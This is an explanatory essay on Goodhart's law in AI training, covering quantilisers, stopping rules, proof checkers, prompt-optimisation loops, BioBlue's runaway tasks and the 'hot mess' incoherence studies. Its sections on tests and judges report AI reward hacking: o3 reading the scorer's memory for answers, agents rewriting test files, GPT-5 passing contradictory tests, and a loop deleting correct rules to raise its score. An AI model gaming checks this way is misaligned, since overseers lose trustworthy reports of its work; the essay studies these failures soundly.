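In general, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the greatest possible gain, where θ is the largest possible angle. Here the threshold is sin 30°, or 0.5. The gain along one face is cos 50°, or 0.64, which is above the threshold, and the gain along the other is cos 70°, or 0.34, which is below it.

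The rule is cautious because it guards against a decline in any possible true reward within the angle. In the example, continuing would have helped if the true reward's direction had been only 40° from the second path. True reward declined in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. That loss could be reasonable if a decline would be disastrous, but it is large if a decline would only make a chatbot slightly worse.

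If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the rule may provide no protection. Developers can estimate the angle by occasionally checking the true reward, for instance by asking experts, but this only works if the experts can recognise good behaviour. The exact calculation is impractical for large problems, and even in these small experiments the researchers had to approximate the path.

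Developers can also keep improving the judge by collecting people's choices about the newest answers and training a new judge before continuing. If each round behaves like the first, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final quality. Retraining the judge requires fresh human judgements, but no estimate of the breaking point. It can't correct mistakes that people keep making. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

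### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how unusual a program's actions can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a program whose task is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan even if it caused a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantiliser, works as follows:

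1. Start with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those human traders use, and how often they use each one.
2. Rank the plans by expected profit.
3. Keep the best fraction q and choose one of them at random, with more common plans more likely.

If q is 0.01, the quantiliser chooses from the most profitable 1% of ordinary plans, and each of these becomes 100 times as likely as before. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would cause a crash. Even if all such plans are in that top 1%, the quantiliser will choose one only once in 10,000 times on average. If one of them had the highest expected profit, a maximiser would choose it every time.

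The same reasoning applies to any kind of harm. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the quantiliser's rule as a formula, in which an action with ordinary probability P(x) gets probability P(x)/q if it is above the cutoff and 0 if below. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's further result that no other method with this limit on each action gets a higher expected score.

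A KL penalty limits only the average change in the model's probabilities, so a single answer can still become much more likely. In the earlier example, a nonsense answer went from one in a million requests to one in a thousand, a 1,000-fold increase. A quantiliser limits the increase for every answer. With q = 0.01, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely, so the nonsense answer could appear at most once in 10,000 requests.

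Best-of-n sampling offers similar protection. An answer can be selected only if it is one of the n samples, so it becomes at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. Quality still fell in the 2022 experiment because this limit on harm does not guarantee good answers, and it is almost meaningless when n is in the millions.

A quantiliser needs a set of ordinary actions that is safe enough, though it doesn't need information about where the proxy fails. If 1% of traders' plans would cause a crash, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might cause one every time. The limit on how much more likely a harmful action can become also multiplies over repeated choices. If the program quantilises three steps separately, a harmful sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this, but requires knowing how common each whole plan is.

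Choosing from the best 1% of human plans also limits usefulness, because even those plans will rarely achieve something no human has done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the strength of optimisation would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it weakens all of a system's planning. It also discusses a narrower limit, in which training ignores any outcome after a set time. This removes the reward for long, elaborate schemes without weakening planning over shorter periods.

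### From an unknown breaking point to a limit

The call by Maier and colleagues for a principled limit on optimisation rests on three steps:

1. Training never produces exactly the behaviour that developers want, and nobody can measure the tails of the errors for human preferences, so developers can't find the breaking point in advance.
2. Systems that act independently can usually score higher if they keep running, gain resources and avoid correction, so strong optimisation favours these behaviours.
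3. A system capable enough to resist correction could cause an irreversible loss of control, so developers should stop before they reach that point.

They suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the capacity of the model. They say that continued optimisation is "liable to" end in loss of control. This wording is fairly careful, because being unable to locate the breaking point does not mean that developers will pass it if they keep optimising.

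Quality may never start to fall, however long a model is trained against a learned judge. It keeps rising if the judge's errors are benign, and true reward never declined in about four-fifths of the experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Those experiments used small artificial problems, so the proportion may be very different for chatbots. Even if quality would eventually fall, developers might stop before then because more training costs too much or brings too little improvement.

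The chance of passing the breaking point also depends on how the risk changes from round to round. If each round of optimisation had an independent 5% chance of passing it, the chance of passing it within 50 rounds would be about 92%. But if the risk started at 5% and halved each round, the total would stay below 10% however many rounds there were. Maier and colleagues would need evidence that the risk doesn't shrink like this. Their claim about independent systems might provide some, since more capable systems could find more ways to exploit an objective. But that is a prediction about such systems, not a consequence of Goodhart's law.

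In some settings, researchers can locate the point where further optimisation makes results worse, so the claim that nobody can is also too strong. Gao and colleagues could predict peak quality for judges of different sizes, and the angle rule finds a safe stopping point from a limit on how much the proxy and the true goal disagree. Both methods need some access to the true goal, so they support Maier and colleagues' narrower point about human preferences in general.

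Developers can also notice a decline after it has begun by asking people to compare the newest version of a model with earlier ones. If the newest is worse, they can return to an earlier version. This is enough when the damage is a batch of poor answers, as it was in the 2022 experiment, but not if the system can prevent people from going back. The case for a limit therefore depends mostly on whether such systems are possible, and much less on whether anyone can find the point where the decline begins.

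Uncertainty about the breaking point also makes the proposed remedy harder to apply. Someone who has no idea where that point is can't know whether a particular limit is below it, and a safety margin requires at least a rough estimate. The argument is a good reason to increase optimisation slowly and check often, but it doesn't show what the limit should be.

### A loop that deleted correct rules

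A decline can be hard to notice when the checking is also automatic. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running programs that improve the instructions, or prompts, given to language models. One model rewrites a prompt, another judges the results, and the program keeps changes that don't lower the score. The programs optimise only the prompts and leave the models' parameters unchanged.

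One of these programs edited the prompt of a model that checked contracts. Human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules, but the software that imported their decisions had a bug. If a record lacked a certain phrase, the software marked the clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer had described a violation. The model correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge compared this answer with the incorrect label and counted it as a mistake. The program then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the model worse at checking contracts.

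The judge had applied the label correctly, so a more accurate judge would have made the same decision. Held-out cases might not have revealed the problem either, if the same software had imported them. A single wrong label would normally cause one wrong result, but this one changed how the model would treat every later contract with the same fault.

In other cases the judge itself was flawed. One judge gave too much credit for certain keywords, so the model added them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the model was no better at finding problems.

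Another failure came from the software around the judge. The task was to rate code from 1 to 5, and the program that was revising the judge's prompt replaced all the marking criteria with a placeholder. The scoring software could then no longer read the model's output, so it gave everything a 3 by default. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the model's earlier ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program therefore selected the ruined prompt as the best, and only a human check revealed the problem.

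Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality, but four rounds of rewriting its criteria brought no overall gain. Asking the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%, though another model had produced most of those ratings. The same prompt had reached 80% agreement on the 15 examples used to tune it, and the gap between 80% and 51.9% is ordinary overfitting.

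Wahi's remedy is to let simple mechanical checks overrule the judge, such as a limit on the size of each change and a check that the output is still readable. Another safeguard is a test that a program can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. The loops also produced some real improvement. On the largest set of contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones.

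This is one engineer's account, most of the test sets were small, and there was no controlled comparison with and without the safeguards. It is good evidence that these failures can happen in working systems, but it doesn't show how common they are. The mechanical checks are also limited to what someone can define exactly, so they can confirm that a prompt still produces readable output but not that a tax rule is correct.

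## Proof checkers and software tests as objectives

A learned judge can only estimate how good an answer is. A computer can check a mathematical proof exactly, so a system optimised to pass that check has no inaccurate estimate to exploit. Software tests, however, cover only some cases, and models sometimes pass them without doing the task. Results from both are mainly evidence about whether strong optimisation is useful, though the mathematical results of 2026 are also evidence about intelligence. Since a proof does nothing by itself, those results show little about danger.

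### How a proof checker gives a reward

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and show that their sum is 2(m + n). Lean accepts this as a proof for all even numbers at once. It would reject a proof with a gap, however persuasive the rest was.

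*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a simple way to train a language model on these verdicts:

1. The model receives a theorem written in Lean and writes a group of complete proofs.
2. Lean checks each proof. It earns the reward for success only if Lean validates all of it. A syntax error or a check that takes too long counts as failure.
3. Training makes the proofs that scored above the group's average more likely.

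A pass shows that the proof is valid, but a failure doesn't show that the theorem is false or that the proof was far from complete. If every proof in a group fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs theorems that the model can prove some of the time.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which gets its training problems in two ways. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on some 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation does little harm at this stage, since proving the wrong theorem is still practice. When AlphaProof can't solve a problem, it generates variants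 and trains only on those and the original. Some variants are easier, so they produce rewards when the original doesn't.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes as silver-medal level. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

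DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses exact scores without training a model on them. People supply a program and a way to score it automatically. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. For the next round, it draws on a varied store of good versions, much as MAP-Elites does. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, and anyone can confirm the result with algebra.

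For a correctly stated theorem, optimising harder against Lean should not produce the gap between score and goal that appeared with learned judges. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's notation, the measure is the goal plus an error, and here the error is zero for every proof that passes, unless Lean has a bug. There is also no reason to stop early, because a proof about all even numbers covers every case, unlike the curve with ten parameters, which went wrong between its ten points.

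### Local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP

In autumn 2026, AI models proved several famous conjectures and produced Lean versions of the proofs. One was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply, but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst one. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. The model found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day.

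On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have a huge number of such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate it quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it must eventually exceed n², n³ and every other fixed power of the grid's width n.

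Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds. Leaving out constants, Anthropic's grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)). Both expressions eventually overtake every power of n. Anthropic's overtakes n², which equals exp(2 log n), once the cube root of log n exceeds 2, when n is about 3,000. It overtakes n³ only when n is about 500 billion. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, so the number actually needed could still be far higher than either bound.

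*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur told *New Scientist* that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

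A Lean version of a proof doesn't show how the model that produced the proof was trained. Lean can check a finished argument whether or not its verdicts were used as a reward in training, and the formal version of the local smoothing proof came after the proof itself. AlphaProof's developers have published its training method, so we know that Lean supplied its reward. We shouldn't assume the same of the 2026 models, or infer that they pursue one fixed goal.

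### Whether Lean checked the right theorem

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, to avoid undefined expressions. This makes x = 0 a solution to 1/x = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics. A system rewarded for proving that a solution exists would immediately find a valid proof.

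A formal theorem can also be narrower than the result announced. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. In December, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional shapes. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a single counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample disproves the conjecture but doesn't establish the papers' further result that there are infinitely many.

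Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it all. But to trust the result, they need to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on.

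Even this shorter check is somewhat less useful if the same kind of model does it. Anthropic's paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis reports that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed version. Copies of one model may misread a definition in the same way, just as KataGo's opponents in self-play shared its blind spot. The kernel would still reject any invalid step, but it wouldn't detect a misreading of the question.

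### Passing tests without doing the task

A software test runs a program on a particular input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts lists, and the only test checks that (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, 2, 3). A program that always prints (1, 2, 3) passes. More tests make this trick harder, but no finite set of tests can cover every possible list.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes the problem to compression. A test reduces everything people care about in a program to a pass or a fail, so very different programs get the same score. The same happens in mathematics when a checker tests only the final answer, because a careful derivation and a lucky guess both pass. The paper also describes a more direct method, in which a coding agent with access to its test files rewrites the tests. A system that can send Lean only a proof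 can't do this, so part of the difference between proof checkers and software tests is what the system can change.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the conditions. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of these tasks, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but its code searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer and returned that.

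In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so a program could pass only by breaking the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of these tasks. This rate measures what a model does when honest work can't succeed, not how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but models also need to see tests to find their own mistakes. Both sets of figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

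Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that developers long used to compare models. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI audited the set in February 2026 and concluded that it had lost its value. Some of the problems had been in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that isn't in the instructions. A model can pass such a test only by guessing the name or remembering it, so a higher score can be a sign of memorisation.

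The company Cognition tried to measure something closer to the goal in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. A maintainer may refuse working code because it is hard to read or will cause trouble later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. The grade is still a proxy, since maintainers also miss bugs, but they would be unlikely to accept a program that prints one stored answer.

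People could replace tests with proofs and use Lean to check that a program is correct for every input. They would then have to define "correct". If the only requirement for the sorting program is that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input is enough to define correct sorting. Nobody knows how to write such a definition for "a website that customers find easy to use".

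### Proof as a proxy for understanding

Mathematicians have raised the same problem about proofs. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

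In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas, so a proof was a good proxy for understanding. It no longer is, because a model can produce a logical proof without giving anyone an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's Lean-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, an answer but not yet a solution.

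In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) says current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs can contain important new ideas, but are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation. OpenAI largely accepts this distinction. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

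So far this is the weaker form of Goodhart's law, in which the measure improves faster than the goal. The medallists also fear the strong form, warning that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster "could destroy fertile ground", because students learn by working on problems and the community develops ideas by discussing solutions. The declaration contains no measurements to support this prediction, and one example counts against it. Gowers (2026) recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he learned a great deal at about 11 from a failed attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem. He began with a case that Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier, so people can learn from problems that have already been solved. However, he didn't know that this case had been solved, and professional researchers usually would.

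Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, has a different reason for not signing. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. For the second group, a proof is close to the goal. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully understood, so checked machine proofs add to what they can build on. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, so AI is only better at maximising a proxy that was already in use.

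Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. This would bring the reward closer to the goal but make it less exact. No program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof, so people or learned judges would have to assess it, and an explanation can seem clear without being helpful.

### Whether solving open problems shows intelligence

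The medallists' argument is about what mathematics is for, so it can be right even if the models are highly intelligent. An ugly proof may take as much skill to find as an elegant one. If intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal, finding a proof that experts had sought for decades is very good evidence of it. This evidence also avoids a weakness of the ARC puzzles, because a model can't have memorised the proof of an open conjecture, though it may have learned many of the ingredients from published work.

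A checker makes the task easier by letting a program try huge numbers of candidates, an objection Pfister and Jud raised about ARC. But there are far too many possible proofs to try them all, and Lean can confirm only a complete one. Like Deep Blue at chess, the program needs a good way to judge which steps are promising.

Gowers leads a group that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by copying how people prove them. He acknowledges that language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights. The difference in method wouldn't matter to Legg and Hutter. The proofs don't settle how intelligent the models are by Chollet's definition, because the models were trained on far more mathematics than any person could read.

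The better objection is that people supplied the questions. Sogge and Valiant had already decided what was worth proving, and De Toffoli and Duede count asking new questions and developing new concepts as a large part of mathematics. A system that could only prove statements it was given would lack those abilities. But OpenAI's model invented an equation while working toward a fixed target, and mathematicians count inventing useful objects as part of developing concepts.

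## Whether today's language models behave like maximisers

KataGo always plays to win, and AlphaProof always tries to satisfy Lean. A chatbot has no such constant target, because its training combined several objectives and each user gives it a different task. Two studies of how language models go wrong on long tasks have nearly opposite conclusions. In the first, models began to increase one quantity without limit, while in the second, their mistakes became less consistent the longer they worked. Both studies bear mainly on whether today's methods could produce a dangerous maximiser, and also on whether more intelligence brings a more fixed goal.

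### Tasks in which more is not always better

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models four simple tasks based on biology and economics. Each run had 100 steps. At each step the model read a few numbers, replied with one or two whole numbers, and received a reward written out as text. It could see all its earlier moves, which never came close to filling its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The tasks were:

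- Harvest: The model chooses how many potatoes to dig up. Those left in the ground multiply, up to a limit, so greedy harvests reduce later ones.
- One level: The model eats to keep a bodily measure near a target, while random changes push the measure up or down. It can't undo overeating, so if the level is too high it has to wait.
- Two levels: The model does the same for two independent measures.
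- Two stores: The model divides up to ten units between two stores. The more a store holds, the less reward another unit brings, so the best policy is to keep the stores about equal.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times on each of two small, cheap models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table gives the verdicts from the project's code page, *BioBlue* by levitation-opensource.

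| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | partly failed | partly failed |
| One level | generally succeeded | generally succeeded |
| Two levels | failed, sometimes extremely | failed |
| Two stores | failed | failed, but mostly succeeded after a hint to balance the stores |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their logs but no failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would mislead because runs go wrong at different steps, and a model that favours the first store in one run and the second in the next would look balanced on average. This is a good reason not to average the amounts, but anyone could still count the failed runs. GPT-4o-mini had ten two-level runs, and the paper prints excerpts from three in which one level ran away, so the failure rate there was at least 30%. Some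 runs succeeded to the end.

### Runs that began well

In one of those three runs, GPT-4o-mini handled both levels well for about 40 steps. It then kept raising the second level when that level was already too high, and the level finished 227 points above its target of 100. In another run, the amount the model consumed for the second level climbed to 325 a step, and the level ended 10,978 points above its target. The model still kept the first level close to its target, so it had not forgotten how to do the task.

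In one two-store run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing each step's ten units fairly evenly. From step 11 it put all ten into the first store at every step the paper prints, and it finished with 1,076 units in one store and 154 in the other. If each store's value were the natural logarithm of its contents, a common formula for diminishing returns, the model would have earned only about three-quarters of the reward of an even split. GPT-4o-mini did much the same in a run where the instructions explicitly said that balancing was beneficial. Pihlakas and colleagues report that models that start doing this usually don't recover.

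### Maximising or counting

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble a runaway optimiser rather than mere confusion. The failures do resemble one, but the models were not maximising their reward. In the two-level task, the reward fell once a level went too far above its target, so a reward maximiser would have stopped eating.

The models might instead have been maximising the level itself. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on rewards leaves a tendency to treat more as better, and that models fall back on it when they are uncertain. But the supply of food was unlimited, so a program maximising the level could have requested a million units at once. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour in the most extreme run looks more like counting in fives than maximising. It requested 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and near the end 310, 315, 320 and 325.

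Other runs contain similar sequences. GPT-4o-mini's allocations to its favoured store went 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and then stayed at the maximum. In the run that ended 227 points too high, its last portions for the second level fell from 10 to 3, mostly one unit at a time, which a maximiser would have no reason to do. In one harvest run, it kept repeating the amounts 2, 3 and 4 while the field stayed full, so it was collecting too little.

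All this fits another of the paper's explanations, that models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent moves instead of following the instructions. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and a history full of rising numbers makes another rising number likely. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation, but adds that nobody knows why the failures occur only when there are two objectives. A model with one level also has a long history it could imitate. Running the tasks without the history would test the explanation directly, since the current readings are enough to choose a good move.

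The February 2026 version of the paper offers two more explanations. The first is that developers may train models on a simple sum of several rewards. If one unit is worth the same in either store, putting all ten in one store earns as much as splitting them, so a model trained that way might never learn to balance. This could explain the two-store failures, but not the runaway levels, because eating more for the second level brought no benefit to offset the overshoot. The second explanation is that long, repetitive conversations may shift a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, somewhat like boredom or stress in people. Pihlakas and Kuriakose advise caution about the human comparison, and their experiment did not measure internal states.

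The explanation affects how dangerous such a model would be. A program that controlled a patient's insulin and kept raising the dose could kill the patient whether it was maximising or only continuing a pattern. But a capable maximiser might also have a reason to stop a nurse from switching it off, which a program continuing a pattern would not.

### A survey about hot messes

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that systems become more single-minded as they get smarter, and proposes that their behaviour tends to become less coherent instead. People, for example, are the most intelligent animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals and often sabotage themselves.

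He tested the idea by asking scientists for their opinions. Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, famous people and organisations. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. He told the second group to judge coherence by how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how well it avoided undermining itself. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

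Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The six people who judged coherence often disagreed, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He also suggests that clever behaviour may be more coherent than it looks. People understand less of what a crow does than of what a sea anemone does, so they could rank the crow lower even if its goals were equally consistent. Commenters made the related point that a simple thing like a thermostat is easy to describe as pursuing one goal, but it would go on heating a room with the window open.

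The choice of organisations could also have produced a false link. Suppose companies become famous by being either very clever or very single-minded. The less clever famous companies will then tend to be single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated among companies in general.

Even if the link is real, a less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein's rough rule is that effective ability equals total ability multiplied by the share that an agent applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of ability that applies 60% of them coherently has 60 effective units, while one with 1,000 units that applies 30% coherently has 300. The second agent is less coherent but five times as effective, so incoherence alone does not guarantee safety.

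### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The survey measured opinions, so Sohl-Dickstein and others later looked for a way to measure coherence in models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to models retrained on different data, where high variance is a sign of overfitting. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only the randomness in its answers and, for some tasks, the examples in the prompt. They then defined:

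error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

The result is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For example, suppose a programming task has four tests, and two models each fail one test per attempt. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, both models have an average squared error of 0.25.

- The first model always fails the same test. Its answers never vary, so the whole error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0.
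- The second fails a different test each time, and each equally often. Its average score on every test is 0.75, which is 0.25 short of a pass, so its squared bias is 0.0625. The remaining 0.1875 is variance, and its error-incoherence is 0.1875 ÷ 0.25, or 75%.

Hägele and colleagues liken the first kind of failure to the paperclip scenario, in which a machine consistently does the wrong thing, and the second kind to an industrial accident. In their example of the second, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

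### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all of which can write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real programming problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. In most tests, each model answered every question at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge questions, it answered three times with each of ten sets of examples in the prompt.

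Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. One reader called the result obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more slips but should not make a model pursue a wrong goal more often.

Hägele and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question, split into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This comparison controls for the average difficulty of the question. But another critic pointed out that some questions may have only a few answers that a short argument can support and many that a long argument can, in which case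 the pattern would come from the questions and not from the models.

Another result suggests that long reasoning doesn't itself cause inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues raised models' reasoning budgets to let them think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. It should have risen if extra reasoning made errors less consistent. A model may instead reason for an unusually long time because it is already unsure.

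Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 answers. If variance makes up 75% of a model's error, averaging ten answers reduces variance to about 23% of the remaining error. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that sends money or deletes files usually can't make ten attempts and average them.

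### The mixed effect of model size

If the hot mess theory is right, larger models should make less consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, using MMLU questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell as models grew on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

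The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM argues in a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that this wording reports mixed results selectively. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons show a clear positive link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two are the survey and an experiment with small artificial models. The mixed result came from the comparison that used real language models, which deserves the most weight.

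In their summary for general readers, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the first version, and the team revised it to make clear that they measured only the make-up of a model's errors.

### A transformer that imitates an optimiser

The experiment with artificial models asked whether a network learns the right objective before it becomes good at pursuing it. Hägele and colleagues used a mathematical landscape shaped like a long, narrow valley. A two-dimensional version would be:

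f(x, y) = ½(x² + 50y²)

The lowest point is at (0, 0), and the ground curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in the other. The experiment worked as follows:

1. An ordinary optimisation program started from many random points and took steps of fixed length downhill.
2. Transformers of different sizes, the kind of network behind language models, learned to predict each step from the current position. They read and wrote the positions as strings of digits.
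3. Each trained network then started from new points and followed its own predictions.

Errors became less consistent as the networks took more steps. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point. However, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the larger networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

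RobertM makes the fair objection that the small networks' bias came from a lack of skill and not from a different goal. Every network learned from examples of a program heading for the right place, so there was no alternative goal to learn. The CoinRun agent could learn to head for the right-hand end of the level instead, and its mistakes were highly consistent. The artificial experiment therefore can't show which kind of error will dominate when training leaves the goal ambiguous.

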